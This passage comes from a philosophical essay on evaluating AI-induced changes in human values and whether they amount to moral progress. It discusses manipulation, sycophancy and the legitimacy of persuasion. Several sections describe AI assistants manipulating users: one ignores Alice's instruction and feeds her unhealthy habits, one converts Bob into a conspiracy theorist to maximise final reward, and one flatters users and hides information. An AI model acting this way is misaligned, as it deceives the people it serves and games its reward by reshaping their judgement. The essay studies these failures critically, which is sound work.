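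Over forty years, the same evidence is no longer enough. There may be no town without AI, reasonable trend lines will have diverged widely, and there are too few past periods of that length to test a simulation. People whom the assistant persuaded will also have raised children, written laws and trained the next assistant on what they wrote. Researchers could still describe several paths the society might have taken without AI, but they would have no good way to tell which one it would have taken.

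## Endorsement by the people who changed

The second proposed substitute for recorded history counts a change as progress if the people who changed approve of it after informed thought about their new values and how they came to hold them. Researchers could apply this test in the town that had the assistant, though they cannot interview the residents of a town that never had it. They would ask the residents who gave up the duty to house ageing parents whether they are glad they did.

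Evaluators who use this standard don't have to estimate how decades of history would have gone without AI or impose their own morals on the town. They also draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, since a daughter who has nursed her father at home knows how hard the old duty was on her. But people can judge a change at different times and with different amounts of information, and their verdicts may conflict.

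### Alice before and after

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. But the assistant's makers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. It ignores her request and supports her bad eating habits, and in the end she is truly satisfied.

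Alice approves afterwards, but she didn't consent beforehand and might have been horrified to see what was coming. Whether she would approve if fully informed is a separate question. If she knew her future medical results and why the assistant had been so reassuring, she might be furious, or she might decide that the burgers were worth it. Nobody can ask a fully informed Alice, so somebody has to work out what she would say.

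People can consent before the assistant influences them, but it is hard to consent to a change of mind in advance. A daughter who agrees to talk to the assistant about her mother's care hasn't agreed to stop believing that she owes her mother a home. If she knew beforehand which arguments would convince her, they would probably have convinced her already.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what it means to endorse one's own desires. People have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him, while a willing addict is happy with it. Similarly, a resident may notice that she now wants her mother to go into a care home, and wish she didn't. She has changed without endorsing the change. But an assistant that can weaken her desire to live with her mother may also be able to weaken her wish to keep that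 desire.

### How endorsement can certify itself

This is the central objection to approval afterwards:

1. People judge a change in their values by the values and beliefs they hold when somebody asks them.
2. An influence that changes people's values can also change the values and beliefs by which they judge that influence.
3. So an influence can produce approval of itself, whether or not it improved anyone's views.
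4. A standard that a system can satisfy in this way is not independent of the system.
5. So approval afterwards can't replace recorded history as an independent standard.

This objection shows that approval isn't enough by itself, but approval still counts as evidence. A woman who learns to read at forty is glad she did, and she judges partly by a love of novels that she acquired through reading. Nobody thinks her approval is worthless, but there is also other evidence that reading is good for her. She wanted to learn before she could read, and reading helps her with things she already cared about, such as giving her children the right dose of medicine.

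A person's endorsement of a change in her views counts for less the more of her judgement the influence has reached. Suppose the assistant has changed only a resident's view of care homes. If she learns that it hid the homes' poor safety records from her, she will be angry, because she still values honesty. If she approved of the change despite knowing this, her approval would count for something. But if the assistant has also persuaded her that a little deception is fine in a good cause, she may approve even after learning about the safety records.

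### Manipulation that pays in one step

Carroll and colleagues turn approval afterwards into a goal for an AI, which they call the *final-reward objective*. The AI chooses a policy π to maximize

E_π[Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Here θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the H steps, and that state's reward function scores every step, including those the person took before changing. Real-time reward instead scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that time.

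The difference is large for Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or turn into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes. With the scores from that example, the totals are:

| Number of steps | Real-time reward: leave him alone | Real-time reward: convert him | Final reward: leave him alone | Final reward: convert him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
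| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob benefits the AI only from the third step, because his initial objection subtracts 100 points. Under final reward, it benefits the AI immediately, because only the converted Bob gives scores, so his initial objection doesn't count toward the total.

Letting Bob score the change itself, as well as the videos he watches, wouldn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such scores might show more clearly what people think about being influenced. But if Bob gives them only after he has changed, he can approve of his conversion too.

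Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with a common way of training chatbots, in which people read several answers and choose the one they prefer. The company then trains the model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. Because people choose after reading, a model could do well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues admit that the comparison is loose. It treats each word or piece of a word as a step that may change the reader's preferences, and it assumes that readers come to each answer in the same state of mind. Training a model on users' ratings of whole conversations would match the objective more closely.

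### Approval at the time and regret later

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much, show that people can like advice that makes them more self-righteous. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine being a person in a quarrel whom users of the online forum Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, then showed them an AI's verdict. Another 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants were randomly assigned to an AI that took their side or one that did not.

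| Effect of an AI that took the person's side, compared with one that didn't | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (seven-point scale) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends (seven-point scale) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

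Participants also trusted the agreeable AI more, and they called it objective or fair about as often as the other one. But in the second experiment, the other AI had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore compare agreeable advice with critical advice, and don't show how far either moved people from what they would have thought after balanced advice. The ratings also measure whether people liked the answers, not whether they approved, on reflection, of how their views had changed.

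*Who's in Charge?*, a paper written partly by employees of the AI company Anthropic, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI model flagged conversations that might disempower the user, for example because Claude confirmed a dubious belief or the user left moral judgements to Claude. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

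The results were mixed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, but those who had apparently acted or made a value judgement against their own values rated them far below average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, most people who had apparently adopted a false belief kept believing it, while people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it, with some writing "it wasn't me".

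The self-certification objection would predict roughly this pattern. Someone who sends her boyfriend a message that doesn't sound like her still has her own values and can regret it when she rereads it, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy judges the conversation as a believer. However, the method partly produces this pattern, because the researchers often used expressions of regret to identify actions and judgements that went against a user's values, so it isn't surprising that these users gave low ratings.

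The study also can't detect later regret unless the user returns to the same conversation to express it. In the larger sample it found no case where a user had actually made a value judgement that wasn't authentically their own, but it warns that this doesn't show there were none. It compares such changes to the way people lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later. So there is good evidence that people often like such conversations at the time, but very little about how many will regret a change in their values.

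Users' approval doesn't automatically make a model worse, either. The same researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. For each prompt, they used a preference model, which scores answers for use in training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. Training of this kind may therefore encourage harmful influence less than training on raw user ratings would, though it didn't remove the problem.

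### Sour grapes

People can also come to approve of their situation without anybody persuading them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form unintentionally because their options are limited. The fox isn't lying when he says he doesn't want the grapes, but his contentment is poor evidence that he is better off without them.

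Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives a more serious example. Malnourished women in a dry region of India had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Philip Kitcher calls a similar condition false consciousness. The women's earlier contentment doesn't show that they had enough to eat. But the programme changed their judgement too, so their later approval of it isn't enough to show that the change was an improvement. Nussbaum can judge the later view better without relying on that approval, because her account of what every person needs for a decent life includes health and adequate food.

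Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences people form by adjusting to limited options are rational and worth acting on. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching isn't necessarily fooling herself. Bruckner separates good cases from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. This test seems right for the dancer, because her injury limited her options without guiding her reflection. It helps less when an AI assistant has both changed a person's preferences and talked her through whether to keep them.

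An assistant might also create sour grapes indirectly. A daughter who can't house her mother, because the council no longer builds houses with a room for grandparents, may come to say that she never wanted to. The town could test this by offering her a house with a spare room. If she changes her mind, her earlier approval probably came from the lack of a room and not from her view of the duty. If she declines, the lack of a room probably doesn't explain her view, but the test doesn't show whether the assistant persuaded her.

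### Asking people who can't go back

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines a person who could become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they tell her that it is wonderful and that she can't understand it until she tries it. Their approval doesn't help her much, since becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy. But her own distaste may not be a good guide either, because she doesn't know what being a vampire is like. Paul thinks that some ordinary choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure. A transformative experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes what they care about, so they can't compare life with and without it by imagining both in advance.

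Consent beforehand can be as unreliable as approval afterwards in judging whether a change is moral progress. A son who has never lived with a frail parent may refuse to consider it, then end up doing it and find that it makes him kinder and that he is glad he did. He would have refused out of ignorance, and he may be glad later because the experience changed him.

Richard Pettigrew's answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to give weight to past, present and future selves and choose by the weighted average of their values. Suppose a daughter now gives living with her mother a score of 8 and a care home a score of 3. After a year with the assistant, she would score them 4 and 7. If w is the weight of her later self and 1 − w the weight of her present self, the averages are:

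- living with her mother: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w
- care home: 3(1 − w) + 7w = 3 + 4w

The care home wins if w is more than five eighths. With equal weights, living with her mother wins 6 to 5. But a more persuasive assistant could make the later self more enthusiastic, so that she scores living with her mother 2 and the care home 10. The care home then wins 6.5 to 5, still with equal weights. The average counts the present self's scores, but an assistant can outweigh them by producing a later self with stronger feelings.

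Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but they are unsure how to choose the weights in practice. If people choose them afresh at each decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. This would also give an assistant another way to influence the daughter, by persuading her that her later self deserves more weight.

### Four possible repairs

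One repair is to tell people how the assistant influenced them before asking whether they approve. This should help when their approval depends on a mistaken belief about that influence, such as thinking the assistant was neutral. But awareness may not be enough. In an extended version of the sycophancy study, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, telling participants that the answer came from an AI made no difference. Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says sycophantic answers still affect users who recognize them as sycophantic.

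People can know that an answer came from an AI without knowing how it changed their minds. In a proper test, the daughter would learn, for example, that the assistant recommended care homes in eight conversations out of ten and never mentioned their cost. In the 2025 experiment with real quarrels, participants learned in a debriefing whether they had talked to an agreeable AI, but only after they had rated it. Asking them to rate it again afterwards would have been useful. Somebody other than the assistant would have to write the explanation, or it could become another way to win people's approval.

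Another repair is to ask people again after some time without the AI, which catches changes that fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, most of AI's effect had faded when people gave new ratings five to ten months later. But in Teng and colleagues' smaller study, moral ratings were still different after two weeks. A lasting change isn't necessarily a bad one, since people also remember good arguments. A break also doesn't undo what people did in the meantime. If the daughter has sold her mother's house to pay for the care home, she has a strong reason to keep believing that the decision was right.

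Researchers could also ask people who resisted the change. Suppose that of every 100 residents, 30 gave up the duty, 40 still believe in it and 30 never did. If all 30 who gave it up approve of the change, approval among those who changed is 100%. If those who never believed in the duty also approve and the 40 believers don't, approval across the whole town is 60%. The believers' dissent is a good reason to look more closely, but not to reverse the verdict. They may have found flaws in the assistant's arguments or refused to listen to any, just as slave owners resisted the arguments for abolition. Their reasons are more useful than their votes, because they may have noticed something the assistant left out.

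The strictest repair requires a person's earlier and later selves to agree. It comes from a debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people towards one of them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. As Carroll and colleagues explain, Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge might have changed how people judge it, so he asks for their agreement both before and after. ParetoUD extends this idea to influence over many steps. It lets an AI influence someone only if every possible version of that person prefers the result to inaction.

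An assistant might evade the requirement by changing someone's beliefs slowly. Suppose a resident's belief in the duty has a strength of 70 out of 100, and at any moment she would accept a change of at most 5 points. Six changes of 5 points bring her to 40. She agrees to each change, but at the start she would have rejected the final result. We could require her original self's agreement instead, but that self could then veto everything she learns later. Under that rule, if a father believed at 25 that he should hit his children and no longer believed it at 40, the change could never count as progress.

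### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious form of fully informed approval comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would predict how people's wishes would develop under these conditions ("extrapolated") and act where the predicted wishes agree ("coherent"). Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for an AI, but one could turn it into a test of progress by asking whether these better-informed people would approve of a change.

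This would correct some of the assistant's influence. If residents turned against the old duty because the assistant exaggerated how safe care homes are, people who knew the facts would discount that reason. But an AI has to start from actual people, and if it starts from the town in year ten, the assistant has already changed their views. More information may not remove the assistant's influence on how people weigh a daughter's career against her mother's wish to live with her, because two people can know all the same facts and still weigh these differently.

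We could start from the residents as they were before the assistant arrived, using whatever records they left, and then check the result by running the same process from the residents of year ten. If both groups reached the same verdict on the old duty, the assistant's earlier influence probably didn't affect the result. If they disagreed, we would need another reason to prefer one starting point.

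But an AI would still carry out the reflection in both cases. It would have to decide which facts people learn first, which arguments they hear and what it means for them to be more the people they wished they were. If the order of the arguments affects the outcome, the AI helps to decide that outcome by choosing the order. Two groups might agree because the same AI led them both to its own view. Agreement would be more convincing if several independently built systems each used a different order, though the gain would be smaller if their developers had trained them on much the same text.

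Carroll and colleagues class this proposal with objectives that give one reward function special authority. They argue that choosing that function takes a moral judgement, and that an AI that serves it may still push the actual person away from it. This happened to Derek, whom an assistant turned into an unhappy poet to serve his earlier ambition. They also doubt that anyone could reach the ideal state of mind. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who defended a similar theory in 1952, thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

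Nobody can ask the better-informed residents whether the AI has predicted them correctly. The AI could show its verdict to the actual residents, but if they rejected it, we couldn't tell whether the prediction was wrong or they hadn't thought for long enough. If they accepted it, that might be because the AI's explanation had persuaded them.

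## When an influence on people's values is legitimate

Under the third proposed substitute for recorded history, evaluators judge how an AI changed people's values, not what those values became. Suppose a daughter in the town no longer believes that she owes her mother a home. Evaluators read her conversations with the assistant and check whether it hid anything from her, played on her guilt or kept her from hearing the other side. They don't consider whether she is right or what she would have believed without the assistant.

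Checking records of what the assistant told the daughter has an advantage over asking whether she approves, because the assistant may have changed her judgement but can't alter records that somebody else keeps. People who disagree about the duty can also agree that nobody should trick her into abandoning it.

### Three people who come to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann develops this idea in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues from three premises:

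1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will increasingly be able to.

She concludes that designers must make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes to people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government gained and uses its power, not whether its policies are good.

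She supports the second premise mainly with a pair of cases. Daniel finds jazz boring and has slept through parts of a concert. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and he comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members feel the same.

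Both end up loving jazz, so the result can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's isn't. Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the change herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it once it has begun. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then worked to weaken her ability to leave.

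Daniel had an odd sort of reason, because he couldn't yet appreciate what he was looking for. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a partial grasp of something good that the person hopes to understand better later. This partly answers L. A. Paul's puzzle about people who can't judge a new life until they have lived it. A son acts on the same kind of reason as Daniel when he suspects that living with his frail father would teach him something and tries it for a month.

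The third case is harder. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommendation algorithm shows Finley video after video about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything, the company had commercial reasons for choosing those videos, and such platforms can be addictive. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account.

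Many conversations with an assistant are probably more like Finley's case than Daniel's or Elsa's. For example, a daughter might ask for a list of care homes and come away with a different idea of what she owes her mother.

### Steering people and holding them in place

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann expects AI systems to cause illegitimate change by making their predictions more accurate through changing the people they predict, which can make a bad forecast look good. She considers these changes illegitimate because people take no meaningful part in them and the system makes them harder to correct, for instance by choosing the order in which people see their options. A commenter on the essay adds that even a benevolent company would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and could get this wrong.

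The opposite failure is to prevent legitimate change. Here Ammann builds on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse:

1. People's values guide their attention, so someone who values health notices food and exercise.
2. When they state a value precisely, often as a number, they attend more closely to what the number captures and less to everything else.
3. They stop noticing the things that would have shown them what the number leaves out.
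4. So they stop revising it, and the number comes to dominate their decisions.

School grades, for example, make it easy to compare pupils but leave out curiosity and wisdom. A school that looks only at grades may forget that it ever cared about those qualities. AI can make this worse by pursuing the stated value more effectively. A manager reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realize that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. But if a program ranks the applications by the firm's existing criteria, it will put that candidate near the bottom, and the manager will never see her.

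Ammann concedes that putting values into words or numbers doesn't always narrow people's attention, and that AI might help people reflect. One reader rejects the whole worry, arguing that people shouldn't want their deepest values to change, only their views about how to serve those values. But the reader grants that people often can't tell the two apart. An assistant that held people to the values they profess would then also preserve their mistakes about what they care about.

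This failure matters a great deal for moral progress. Suppose an assistant had learned a planter's values in 1780 and served them well, finding him sermons he agreed with and cheaper ships. It would not have manipulated him, so it would not have broken a rule against illegitimate persuasion. But it would have made him less likely to encounter an argument against slavery. Ammann appeals to John Stuart Mill's reasoning about liberty, which is that people have often been wrong about what is right, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

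Surveys are also bad at detecting it, because the answers don't change. If 70% of a town supports a duty before the assistant arrives and 70% still does ten years later, people may have reconsidered the duty and kept it, or they may have stopped thinking about it.

### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation and teaching

To apply the criterion, evaluators have to tell different kinds of influence apart. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes three. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, by offering reasons or incentives she can turn down. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. Manipulation influences her covertly, by exploiting a weakness in how she decides.

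| What happens to the daughter | Kind of influence | Does she see how it works? | Can she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains what nursing her mother would do to her income | persuasion | yes | yes |
| The council threatens to evict them both unless her mother goes into a care home | coercion | yes | not at an acceptable cost |
| The assistant raises the subject when she is exhausted, having learned that she gives in more easily then | manipulation | no | in principle, but she doesn't know what she is up against |

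Someone who acts under coercion can say exactly why she did it. A daughter whom a council coerces into abandoning a duty, for example, may still believe in that duty and hate the council. Manipulation is the greater danger to people's values because a manipulated person may mistake the new view for her own.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Allen Wood thinks a manipulative influence bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making. Robert Noggle thinks it moves her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, for example by making her believe something false or feel guilty for no good reason. Susser and colleagues think it depends on whether the person is aware of the influence. If friends wave fine martinis at a man who shouldn't drink, they make him want something he has reason not to want, but on this view they haven't manipulated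 him, because they do it openly.

The disagreement matters for sycophantic AI, whose flattery reportedly sways even users who recognize it. This can count as manipulation on Noggle's account, but is hard to classify that way on an account based on awareness. The flattery can also fail Ammann's criterion, because it makes it harder for users to change course. Openness alone therefore seems too weak a test of whether an influence is legitimate.

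Teaching fits none of these categories neatly. Children can't walk out of school, and at first they can't judge what they learn, so their education begins with little self-determination. Ammann still wants to test her account on parenting and education. One plausible condition is that teaching should leave pupils better able to question it later. A teacher who explains why slavery was wrong and lets the class argue about it meets this condition better than one who punishes doubt. Evaluators could apply the same condition to an assistant by checking whether, after a year of conversations, the daughter can think through her mother's care better by herself or needs the assistant to tell her what she thinks.

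### Values with the wrong history

Harry Frankfurt's account of endorsement considers only a person's present desires. Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that this isn't enough. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works day and night because she loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. The dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has her secretly brainwashed, and she wakes up with values just like Ann's. She reflects on her new devotion to work and approves of it, as Ann does. Yet only Ann's devotion seems to be her own. Since both women now have the same values and approve of them, the difference must lie in how they acquired those values.

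On Mele's view, the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she can't in practice get rid of. The case would be different if she had arranged the procedure herself.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes another historical test. A desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. This test gives a clearer answer about Finley, whose love of jazz is Finley's own if seeing how the algorithm chose the videos wouldn't have led Finley to resist it.

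Neither test requires people to form their values without influence. Susser and colleagues call the uninfluenced person a fiction, and they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in describing an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". The daughter learned the old duty from her parents and her church, and it is still her own. But that influence also means her earlier views aren't automatically legitimate. If her parents beat the duty into her, she may have acquired it less legitimately than the value the assistant encourages.

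### A good change by hidden means

Suppose an assistant learns that a father hits his son. It has found that he is most easily moved late at night, so it waits until then and brings up true stories about lonely old men whose sons never visit. He doesn't know that it chose the stories and the hour for their effect on him. After a month the father stops hitting the boy and is glad that he stopped.

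This is manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, which doesn't require false beliefs. It is also illegitimate by Ammann's criterion, because the father didn't begin the change and couldn't have redirected a process he didn't know about. Yet the boy is much better off. The sensible verdict is that the change was good but the assistant wronged the father by causing it. Legitimacy therefore can't answer the evaluation question by itself, because it concerns the assistant's conduct, and bad conduct can have a good result.

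One reader of Ammann's essays argues that some illegitimate changes are acceptable, such as a change that a person would endorse both now and with more knowledge but couldn't stop once it had started, like crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann finds this argument appealing, but replies that there may be no single better-informed version of a person, and that we don't know what such a version would accept. She also admits that her standard limits what we could achieve. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for each of them. She accepts this limit because she fears that giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

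The bridge is a stronger objection to one half of her criterion than to the other. Somebody who steps onto it can see that there is no stopping place, just as a patient who checks into a locked clinic knows about the locks. Both have directed the change by choosing to begin it, and Mele's exception for procedures that people arrange themselves would cover them. Her criterion should probably allow such changes too. The father's case is different because he never agreed to begin one.

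### A fair argument from a far better speaker

Now suppose the assistant is completely open. It tells the daughter that it will argue for care homes, and it uses only true and relevant arguments. In trials, AI has already changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, and Ammann sees little reason to expect human psychology to resist a superintelligent persuader.

This counts as persuasion because nothing is hidden. But suppose 60 of 100 residents would reject the duty if the assistant argued against it, and 60 of the same 100 would accept it if the assistant argued for it. Then at least 20 of them would adopt whichever view the assistant defended. They would have heard good reasons and been free to walk away, yet the assistant's choice of side would have determined what they believe.

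A brilliant barrister has the same advantage over a jury, which is one reason courts let both sides have a barrister. The assistant could argue both sides with equal skill, and the daughter could wait a week before deciding, though the order of the arguments might still affect her. The more persuasive the speaker is, the less it matters that the daughter was free to disagree, and the more evaluators need to know who chose the side and whether she heard an equally able case for the other one.

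### Ten thousand fair conversations

The criterion works least well for influences that are harmless one at a time. Suppose each of the town's 10,000 adults has an open and accurate conversation with the assistant every year about what families owe each other. In nearly all of these conversations, the assistant mentions a daughter's career before her mother's loneliness. Nobody would object to the order in a single conversation, and anyone who noticed it could ask for more about the mother. But over ten years, support for the duty falls by 15 points.

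Before the assistant came, people took these questions to aunts, priests and friends, who leaned in different directions. Suppose there are n such advisers, each with the same number of residents to advise. If their influences are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of σ, then their combined influence on the town has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

If σ is 5 points, this is about 0.16 points with 1,000 advisers and the full 5 with a single assistant. Real advisers are not independent, since priests may answer to the same bishop and aunts may read the same newspaper. The town was therefore never as well protected as the formula implies, but it is even less protected when everyone has the same adviser.

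Each resident in this story has little to complain about individually, but the town as a whole does. Somebody at the company, or some accident of training, pushed its morals in one direction, and the residents had no say in it. Accounts of manipulation don't readily cover this kind of case, and Susser and colleagues deliberately limit theirs to influence over individuals.

Ammann's questions also apply to the town. Can the residents find out which way the assistant leans, and can they do anything about it? If a local paper had reported the pattern, and people could easily have switched to an assistant with a different one, the 15-point fall would look more like residents changing their own minds. If nobody could have known, it would look more like Finley's case repeated 10,000 times. Evaluators can't settle this by reading one conversation, so they have to compare thousands.

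### Would she have changed had she known?

Judging legitimacy only partly avoids hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened without AI. Whether the assistant disclosed its aims and whether the daughter asked for its opinion are facts about what happened. But whether she could have stopped depends on what would have happened if she had tried. Christman's test depends on whether she would have resisted if she had paid attention, and Wood's definition refers to the ways of choosing that she would endorse if she were thinking clearly.

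These counterfactuals are much narrower than the no-AI path, though, because they concern one person and a few facts about a conversation rather than a whole town over ten years. Researchers can test some of them. They could randomly choose 100 of 200 residents and tell them, before they use the assistant, that it tends to favour care homes. Suppose 30 of the uninformed residents then give up the duty. If 28 of the informed residents do too, not knowing probably made little difference. If only 10 do, about 20 of the 30 changes depended on not knowing. Telling residents afterwards would be a weaker test, because by then the assistant might have changed how much they mind.

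Even a clear result needs interpreting. A novel may move a reader less if somebody first explains how it works, but she has no grievance against the novelist. So it is better to ask whether the daughter would have objected than whether she would have changed her mind. The experiment also can't show which 20 people depended on not knowing.

The commenter on Ammann's essay would base legitimacy on natural preference shifts, the changes a person would have gone through without the AI. To apply this third standard, evaluators would again have to estimate what would have happened without the AI.

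### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies already publish rules on influencing users. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the long document the company uses to train its assistant Claude, and warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to it. That document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is close to Wood's account and shares Mele's idea of bypassing. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic suggests treating it as a warning sign of manipulation if the person would be upset to learn how Claude was influencing them. This is a counterfactual of the smaller kind, and the father with the bedtime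 stories might well be upset.

Anthropic also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and of making everybody's opinions more alike, because Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Elsewhere, Anthropic advises Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to treat its reply as a policy. This seems the right way to think about the town, because the fault there lay in the pattern of replies and not in any one of them.

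The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, came out in 2024 and included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That default protects people from steering, but a model that took it literally would never have challenged the planter. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces a later version, says the company wants models to help people make their own best decisions without steering them in pursuit of an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that this rules out stressing some viewpoints and leaving out others. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists another rule against helping anyone with the targeted manipulation of political views. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible.

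Some of these commitments bind the company as well as the model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Without that promise, a company could bias every conversation at once by adding a single sentence. But the promise covers only deliberate bias, and the assistant in the town could have picked up its habit of mentioning careers first without anyone intending it.

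A rule that requires balance also has to specify when it applies. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Planters in 1780 had something like a consensus in favour of slavery. An assistant that judged consensus by their views could have followed this rule and never mentioned the case for abolition unless asked. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reflect on ethics in ways they would endorse, and to tell them things they may not want to hear. Those instructions would have mattered more for the planter than the rule about balance.

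## Moral progress defined by the procedure that produces it

Pure proceduralists about moral progress hold that a change counts as progress solely because the right procedure produced it, and they accept no separate standard for the result. With a separate standard, we can condemn an assistant for manipulating a father into no longer hitting his son and still welcome the result. Pure proceduralists judge only the procedure. If the town had followed the right one when it moved away from the duty to house ageing parents, they would call the change progress without needing a moral standard for the result or an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant.

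A more modest view is that a good procedure only makes progress more likely. People who hold either view might organize much the same meetings, but they disagree about how to judge a terrible decision made by a well-run meeting.

### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described three ways a procedure can be related to a fair outcome. If one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, she will cut equal slices, so the procedure guarantees a result that we already considered fair. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but it sometimes fails. Before a series of fair bets, there is no right answer about who should end up with the money. Whatever the players end up with is fair because the bets were fair.

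Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, applies the same distinction to moral change:

| | What the procedure does | Standard for judging the result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect procedural progress | guarantees a progressive change | independent of the procedure |
| Imperfect procedural progress | makes a progressive change more or less likely | independent of the procedure |
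| Pure procedural progress | makes the change progressive | none apart from the procedure |

Suppose a town assembly follows every rule and votes to end daily help for frail people who live alone. Someone who thinks the procedure is imperfect can say it failed, as a fair trial fails when it convicts an innocent woman. A pure proceduralist has to either find a rule the assembly broke or accept the vote as progress.

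Lane still thinks the pure version is worth considering. People could use it to learn how to make progress without first settling the ultimate moral goals, and it requires no moral facts beyond human practice. It could also explain why some reform movements succeeded and others failed. Its defenders would look for the right procedure by studying what the clearest cases of progress, such as the abolition of slavery, had in common. But those cases may have no common method, or they may have had economic causes and little to do with moral inquiry.

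### Kitcher's ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has worked out the most detailed candidate for such a procedure. Kitcher (2012) presents ethics as a response to the difficulties of living together, for which human societies have tried out remedies over tens of thousands of years. The underlying difficulty, in his view, is that people have only a limited ability to respond to each other's needs. His *Moral Progress* (2021) proposes a method for dealing with it that he calls *democratic contractualism*. Its centre is an ideal conversation that meets three conditions:

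- Everyone whom the decision might affect takes part, or at least has their perspective represented.
- The participants have the best available information.
- They regard each other as equals and with sympathy.

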